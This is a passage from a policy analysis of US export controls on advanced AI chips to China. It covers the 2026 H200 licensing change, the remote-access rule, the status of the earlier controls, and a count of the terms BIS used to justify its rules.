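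Lutnick agreed with the December 2024 rule that a Chinese chip industry independent of foreign suppliers would be bad for the United States. BIS tried to prevent this by withholding memory and chipmaking machines, while Lutnick wanted to make independence less attractive by supplying finished chips. The two policies can work together, since a country that cannot make enough chips has more reason to buy them. But BIS had linked self-sufficiency to China's armed forces, whereas Lutnick's argument is mainly about competition for customers.

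### The H200 licensing rule

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to Pillsbury (2026), an American law firm. The H200 has faster memory than the fastest H100 but the same processor, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832, more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule put a chip in its most restricted tier.

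ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Congress does not let BIS restrict exports for any of these purposes. They are easier to defend as reasons for relaxing a control, because Congress told the executive to consider how controls affect the economy.

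The change took effect on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new policy covers chips already on sale in the United States that have:

- a TPP below 21,000; and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

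These limits are just above the specifications of existing products. AMD lists the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and its memory runs at 6,000 gigabytes per second. The second limit also restricts memory speed, which the 2023 threshold did not cover.

BIS explained the change in two sentences, citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. In October 2023 BIS had treated leadership as something the controls should not undercut, and Sullivan had used it to argue for tighter controls. BIS now gave it as the reason for loosening them, without explaining how selling H200s to China would preserve that leadership. In a BIS press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology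 ecosystem".

The preamble does not mention weapons of mass destruction, surveillance, frontier models, military-civil fusion or Chinese self-sufficiency. BIS did not retract any of these reasons, and an exporter must still certify that the sale does not break the controls on military users and uses. But in 2022 BIS had argued that such controls were inadequate in China because sellers could no longer tell where their goods would end up, and it did not explain why they now could.

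Several of the other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity needed for them, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. BIS said the conditions were meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. This is close to Sullivan's idea of a lead, with a numerical limit added. The aim is relative, because it allows China to gain computing power as long as the United States still has more, whereas an army's ability to use AI for targeting depends on its absolute computing power.

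An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they are exported. Morgan Lewis notes that a tariff on chips with the same performance limits began at the same time. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so routing them through the United States probably lets the government collect its share.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Tencent could therefore get a licence more easily for an H200 in Shenzhen than for one in Frankfurt. If the main worry were the Chinese armed forces, one would expect the opposite, since a chip in Germany is harder for them to reach.

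### Whether selling keeps China dependent

Supporters of the sales can make a better argument than BIS did. Developers write and tune their software for particular chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes months. A Chinese chipmaker also needs customers to pay for its next design and to find faults in the current one. Huawei may lose an order each time a Chinese company buys an H200. Meanwhile, American developers can buy newer chips, and Nvidia can spend its Chinese earnings on research, as a commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out.

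The argument's weak point is its assumption that H200 sales would take orders from Huawei. If Chinese companies want more AI chips than Huawei can make, Huawei will sell everything it makes anyway, and the H200s will add to China's total. The December 2024 controls on memory and equipment were meant to limit how many chips Huawei could make. The better those controls work, the more each H200 adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip.

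Critics can also cite BIS's 2023 case against the H800, a less powerful chip than the H200. Anyone who accepted that case would need a reason to allow the H200 in 2026. One possible reason is that Nvidia had newer chips by then, so the H200 no longer gave China the best. That fits the aim of staying ahead of China, but it doesn't remove the military risk, because an AI model that can guide a drone can still do harm when better models exist.

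China's response so far has been awkward for the supporters. When BIS posted the rule in January, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). In August China allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that this was too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already cornered the market.

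A government that licenses imports can allow in foreign chips where it is short of them and protect its own manufacturers everywhere else, which makes it hard for another country to make it dependent. Supporters of the sales could reply that China had learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, and that the sales came too late to undo this.

Few chips have arrived, so the critics' fear is also largely untested, but many more could follow. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records a House committee released in November 2026. The records list the chips as approved, not shipped.

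### Remote access and "super intelligence"

In October 2023, BIS asked the public what to do about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It answered with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, BIS had followed a 2009 advisory opinion that cloud computing was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

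BIS requires a licence for the chips if the seller knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It still does not require one for the rental itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit on computing power as a combined TPP of 12 million across data centres that are linked and run as a unit. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence too.

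The limit corresponds to about 758 of the fastest H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips would take a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A customer could still rent from several unconnected providers, as CSET had warned.

BIS gave a familiar reason. It wanted to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train and run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. Its examples were:

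- more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons;
- cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption";
- "algorithmic theft";
- "weaponized disinformation".

Weapons and cyber attacks come from the earlier rules. Disinformation had appeared in the January 2024 proposal on cloud customers but not among the reasons for the chip controls. The list omits surveillance and the danger, cited by BIS in December 2024, that AI could help non-experts make weapons. As in December 2024, BIS named running models as well as training them.

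BIS wrote of "advanced SI models", where SI stands for "super intelligence". It explained in a footnote that an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The phrase refers to the same kind of models that BIS had previously called advanced AI models, and does not express a new fear about machines that surpass people.

The rule exempts data centres from needing a licence to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because BIS judged that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". In 2023 BIS had applied the same chip limit to recommender systems and military AI. It now accepted that it could separate at least one civilian use from the rest, which weakens the argument from military-civil fusion. The distinction is easier to apply when chips are rented than when they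 are sold, because the data centre operator keeps the chips and can check on the customer. But a company might still train another kind of model and call it a recommender.

BIS also began to require licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass the chips on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

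The rule fits poorly with the wish to keep China dependent. A Chinese developer who rents American chips abroad uses American software and pays for American hardware. The provider can cut off the developer's access at any time, but could not do so if the developer owned an H200 in Shanghai. The rule is easier to reconcile with the H200 policy if the government mainly wants to approve each large transfer of computing power, since it reviews applications under both case by case. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule brought remote access into line with the controls on shipments, and that the United States was also committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the reasons in this preamble are not only those of BIS.

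### What remains of the 2023 and 2024 controls

| Control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023 chip limits | Still decide which chips need a licence; since January 2026, BIS reviews sales to China of chips up to about the H200's class case by case |
| 2023 rule on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | In force |
| 2023 extension to 43 other countries | Replaced in January 2025, uncertain from May 2025, restored in November 2026 |
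| 2024 limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Still on the Control List |
| Restrictions on supplying advanced chip plants | Still in the regulations; the H200 rule changed only the policy for finished chips |

In January 2025, BIS moved its rule on foreign subsidiaries to a different section of its regulations and issued a worldwide rule. When it stopped enforcing the worldwide rule, some exporters could have concluded that the older requirement for subsidiaries had lapsed too. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said the older requirement had remained in force because it predated the worldwide rule. But data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026).

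BIS also tightened its rules for factories outside China that make chips for Chinese designers. Since January 2025 a factory has had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. BIS wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries, so it was still trying to obstruct Chinese-designed chips while it licensed American ones. The memory control now has a similar effect, since Samsung cannot freely sell HBM to Huawei but Nvidia can apply to sell China an H200 with even faster memory attached.

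BIS suspended one measure that would have strengthened the Entity List. On 30 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, which would have stopped those organisations from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Six weeks later BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. The White House had offered the suspension as part of a trade agreement with China. The risk that listed organisations would buy through subsidiaries had not changed since September, so the government gave up a security measure for at least a year in return for trade concessions.

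## Whether the reasons changed or only the wording

After its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to say much more about China's wish to make its own chips. The word "frontier" is a poor guide to how the government's reasons changed, because BIS used it twice in that rule's national security section, both times in connection with military dangers, and then hardly used it again.

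### Counting the terms

The full preambles are hard to compare because BIS responded to public comments on 78 topics in the chip rule and to none in the 2022 preamble. The counts below therefore cover the summary and opening section of each rule, where BIS explained the background and its reasons. A separate column covers the chip rule's national security section, because BIS introduced the new terms there.

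The table counts only the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for the rule being issued. It leaves out commenters' words, quotations from statutes and intelligence reports, and accounts of earlier rules and Entity List decisions. In the equipment rule, for example, BIS wrote that it had imposed the 2022 controls to restrict China's military modernization. That sentence is not counted because it explains earlier controls, but the next paragraph is, because BIS wrote that the concerns in it "require" the new controls. A pair such as "indigenous and self-sufficient" counts once.

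| Term | Oct 2022, opening | Oct 2023 chip rule, opening | Oct 2023 chip rule, national security section | Oct 2023 equipment rule, opening | Dec 2024, opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Military modernization" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similar aims ("defense modernization", "modernize", "surpassing", "world-class military") | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
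| Surveillance or human rights | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI, in any phrase | 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Frontier | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Foundation model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-scale AI model or system | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indigenous, self-sufficient or "independent and controllable" production | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The openings are about 1,800 words long in October 2022, about 1,000 in each October 2023 rule and more than 2,500 in December 2024. Dividing term counts by length would not help much, since large parts of the later openings list amendments or retell earlier rules. Comparing terms within one text is safer. In October 2022 BIS mentioned weapons of mass destruction six times and domestic production once. In December 2024 it mentioned weapons of mass destruction twice and domestic production five times.

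The choice of passages matters little for the 2022 rule. In that rule's whole preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned weapons of mass destruction nine times and never used any of the three terms for large AI models. The choice matters more for December 2024, because BIS made its main case about AI after the opening, in the passage on "large-scale AI models". The word "frontier" appears once in the December 2024 preamble, in a remark about memory.

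Excluding summaries of earlier rules and quotations from the statute also lowers some counts. With that material included, the December 2024 opening would have eight mentions of surveillance or human rights instead of two. BIS chose to repeat those older reasons, so a low count does not mean it had dropped them.

The rows on military strength show another weakness of counting. The phrase "military modernization" almost disappears after 2022, but BIS kept writing about the same subject. In 2023 it wrote of China surpassing the United States and its allies, and in 2024 of China building a world-class military.

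### Did frontier AI replace the military reason?

If concern about frontier AI had replaced the military reason, BIS would likely have described dangers from AI that did not depend on China's armed forces, and used less military language as it wrote more about AI. Mentions of weapons of mass destruction fell from six to one, which seems to fit this explanation.

But most of the fall in mentions of weapons of mass destruction comes from how BIS divided up the subject. In 2022 it dealt with chips, chipmaking equipment and the activities of Americans in one document. Seven of the nine mentions in that document's preamble are in passages about making chips or about Americans who help Chinese plants. In 2023 BIS left most of its discussion of Americans' activities to its answers to the public, a part of the preamble that the table does not cover. It mentioned weapons of mass destruction another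 seven times there.

The national security section of the October 2023 chip rule discusses AI more heavily than any of the other texts, and every danger it describes is military. BIS stated no objection to frontier models apart from what they could do for the Chinese military. Among the agency's own reasons, the opening of the December 2024 rule mentions AI once and a world-class military three times. Of the possible explanations, the weakest is that BIS replaced one reason with another.

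### Did it become an additional reason?

A reason is additional if it could justify some control even where the older reasons did not apply. BIS would probably also have mentioned such a reason in more than one place and kept it in later rules.

The evidence that the reasons changed in October 2023 is weak. BIS used the new terms in the chip rule but not when it explained the equipment rule or the Entity List additions of the same day, and the only uses it linked to those terms were military.

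The evidence that the reasons changed is stronger for December 2024. BIS wrote that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, which would be dangerous even if no army were involved. Counting terms would not reveal this change, because BIS used "weapons of mass destruction" both for the weapons of a nuclear-armed state and for those that amateurs might build.

BIS cited other purposes as the legal basis for the memory control, so concern about AI that helps non-experts was at most a minor new reason in December 2024.

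### Or did it only describe the military threat more exactly?

The remaining explanation is that BIS had always wanted to keep advanced chips from strengthening China's armed forces, and by 2023 it better understood how the chips would do so. If so, BIS would be expected to mention military uses alongside the new terms and to present the new rules as corrections to the old ones. It did both in October 2023. Raimondo's claim that the goal had not changed also fits this explanation.

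An answer in the equipment rule also supports this explanation. Exporters had asked for a list of the Chinese plants they should avoid. BIS replied that it preferred to name organisations where it could, and pointed to Biren, Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, the 13 organisations it was adding to the Entity List that week. BIS said they "have developed large AI models and AI chips for defense purposes". In the Entity List rule, it had cited only their work on advanced chips.

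If the claim is accurate, it provides the link between large models and China's defence sector that the chip rule lacks. But BIS named no model or military customer, and oddly, it made this important claim only in a reply about compliance. BIS may have known more than it could publish, or someone may have summarized the Entity List decision loosely. Either way, the reply shows that at least some officials thought of large models as military products.

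A more exact description can also change what the controls cover. When BIS based its 2023 limits on what a chip could do in AI training, the controls reached more products and more civilian buyers, even though the stated purpose was still military.

This explanation accounts for October 2023 better than the other two do, but it does not predict the later concern about non-experts or account for the largest change in the table.

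### Self-sufficiency in the controls before the reasons

None of the three explanations mentions domestic production, which BIS raised once in the opening of the 2022 rule and five times in the opening of the December 2024 rule. BIS's actions changed less than its wording. The 2022 rule already restricted goods for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China, with a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence. BIS did not put an "independent and controllable" chip industry at the centre of its argument until two years later.

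BIS had also restricted Chinese companies that sent their own advanced chip designs to foreign factories. In 2022 it justified this by the "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips ending up in military use in China. Although this reason was military, the control hindered Chinese chip designers generally.

BIS began to explain the restriction on toolmakers in October 2023, after companies complained about it. One commenter argued that China could safely make equipment for older chips, since this would not affect America's ability to restrict advanced ones. BIS disagreed, writing that restricting China's production of such equipment was "critical for the effectiveness" of its controls on chip plants, and elsewhere that Chinese-made equipment would "erode" them. The reasoning is that a plant that can buy its machines from a Chinese supplier does not need an American licence.

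At that stage self-sufficiency was a threat to the controls, and BIS still had to justify them on other grounds. It also accepted that its restriction on toolmakers was too broad, so it limited the restriction to goods on the Commerce Control List and gave companies from the United States and certain partner countries a temporary licence to keep using suppliers in China.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called an independent chip industry a critical factor in building a world-class military. This changed the argument as well as the wording, because BIS now treated China's chip industry as a danger even apart from its effect on earlier controls. But BIS used the new argument to justify a policy it had begun in 2022, so the change is weak evidence that officials had a new aim.

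### How the law shapes the wording

BIS can use its powers only for the purposes Congress listed, so its stated reasons could look stable even if officials' concerns had changed. This effect can be strong, as with the controls on Americans' activities, which Congress authorised mainly to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Several commenters doubted that advanced chips belonged under the heading of weapons of mass destruction. One asked why an American who knew of no prohibited use should need a licence because of a "BIS theory" that the work could involve such weapons. BIS replied that China's use of chips in weapons-related work justified a stricter duty to check. In another answer, it acknowledged that some of the restricted activities might be unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, but it saw "a significant possibility" that they would be related.

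Another commenter pointed out that no American ally had told its citizens that helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips could in itself support such weapons. BIS answered that it had adjusted the rule for Americans who work for companies from allied countries, but it did not defend the connection to weapons.

BIS may well have believed in the connection to nuclear weapons, since it had acted against Chinese supercomputers over nuclear work as early as 2015. But the seven mentions in its 2023 answers reflect how often it had to defend one legally awkward control, so they are a poor measure of how much it worried about nuclear weapons compared with AI.

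Legal labels can also change while the concern stays the same. In 2022 BIS filed its new equipment controls under "regional stability". A year later it added controls on the same machines under "national security", because it expected the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, to adopt the controls. BIS described the underlying concerns as "ongoing".

The wording of the law therefore makes repeated reasons in the preambles less informative than they seem. A new reason is more informative, because BIS had no legal need to add one. The remark about non-experts is an example, since BIS could have justified the memory control without it.

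### Artificial general intelligence and dates

In the reasons it gave in the four rules, BIS did not mention artificial general intelligence, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or a model that escapes human control. It also gave no date by which it expected any AI capability to arrive.

It did mention 2027, 2030 and 2049, but these are target dates China had set for its armed forces or for AI. The closest thing to a forecast is the intelligence community's 2021 statement about the growth of China's nuclear stockpile.

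The published case for the controls therefore does not depend on any forecast about AI. Someone who thinks artificial general intelligence is impossible could accept all of BIS's military arguments. Because BIS gave no date, it also set no point at which the public could judge whether its concern had been justified. It promised instead to keep reviewing the controls and their numerical limits.

The lack of a forecast in the rules is much weaker evidence of what officials believed. An official who expected artificial general intelligence within five years would still have had to justify a rule by military potential, weapons proliferation or foreign policy. A forecast would have added little to that legal case and given critics something easy to attack. BIS was also writing for exporters, who need to know which chips require a licence and have no use for a prediction of when AI will match people.

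BIS included loss of control as a danger in its September 2024 proposal but omitted it from the December rule. That omission is somewhat more informative than the absence of artificial general intelligence, for which no such comparison is possible.

A word search can also make a change in wording look like a change in reasons. For example, it would find "super intelligence" in the November 2026 rule on remote access, where the phrase is only the new official name for AI.

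### How outsiders read the rules

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and published its own summaries of them in October 2023. The summaries may not use the commenters' exact words, but they show how commenters understood the rule before BIS had used the word "frontier".

One commenter thought the rule's purpose was to prevent human rights abuses and protect international security by making it harder for the Chinese government to attain "advanced AI capabilities". Another had the more traditional worry that a Chinese chipmaker might buy American equipment and resell a whole production line to a company that makes military products, and wanted much stricter controls. A member of Congress shared the goal of protecting national security but passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad.

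These readers already saw AI as part of the policy, and some saw it as the main part, which is further evidence that the terms introduced in 2023 described something the 2022 rule had already restricted. CSIS thought the intention behind the rules had not changed in October 2023, while CSET saw a broader aim in BIS's question about cloud computing. The two judgments are compatible because CSIS was assessing the controls and CSET was assessing an idea that BIS had not yet adopted.

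China's Commerce Ministry rejected the official reasons altogether and accused the United States of misusing national security as a justification. If the ministry was right, concerns about AI and the armed forces would not explain the controls, and the changes in wording would matter little.

The rules contain some evidence for this view. In December 2024 BIS wrote that China's chip policy harmed American technology leadership. In the equipment rule, it agreed with a commenter that difficulty obtaining American goods might push companies to move supply chains out of China. It added that companies were also weighing the risks of economic coercion and intellectual property theft there, which are largely commercial concerns.

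Other decisions fit the ministry's view less well. In 2023 BIS dropped its control on one type of machine for depositing thin layers of cobalt, after a commenter explained that manufacturers had long used such machines for much older chips, such as those made at 65 nanometres. A government that wanted to hold back China's whole chip industry would have had reason to keep the control. But the commenter also said buyers could get the machines outside the United States, so keeping the control might have reduced American companies' sales without depriving China of anything.
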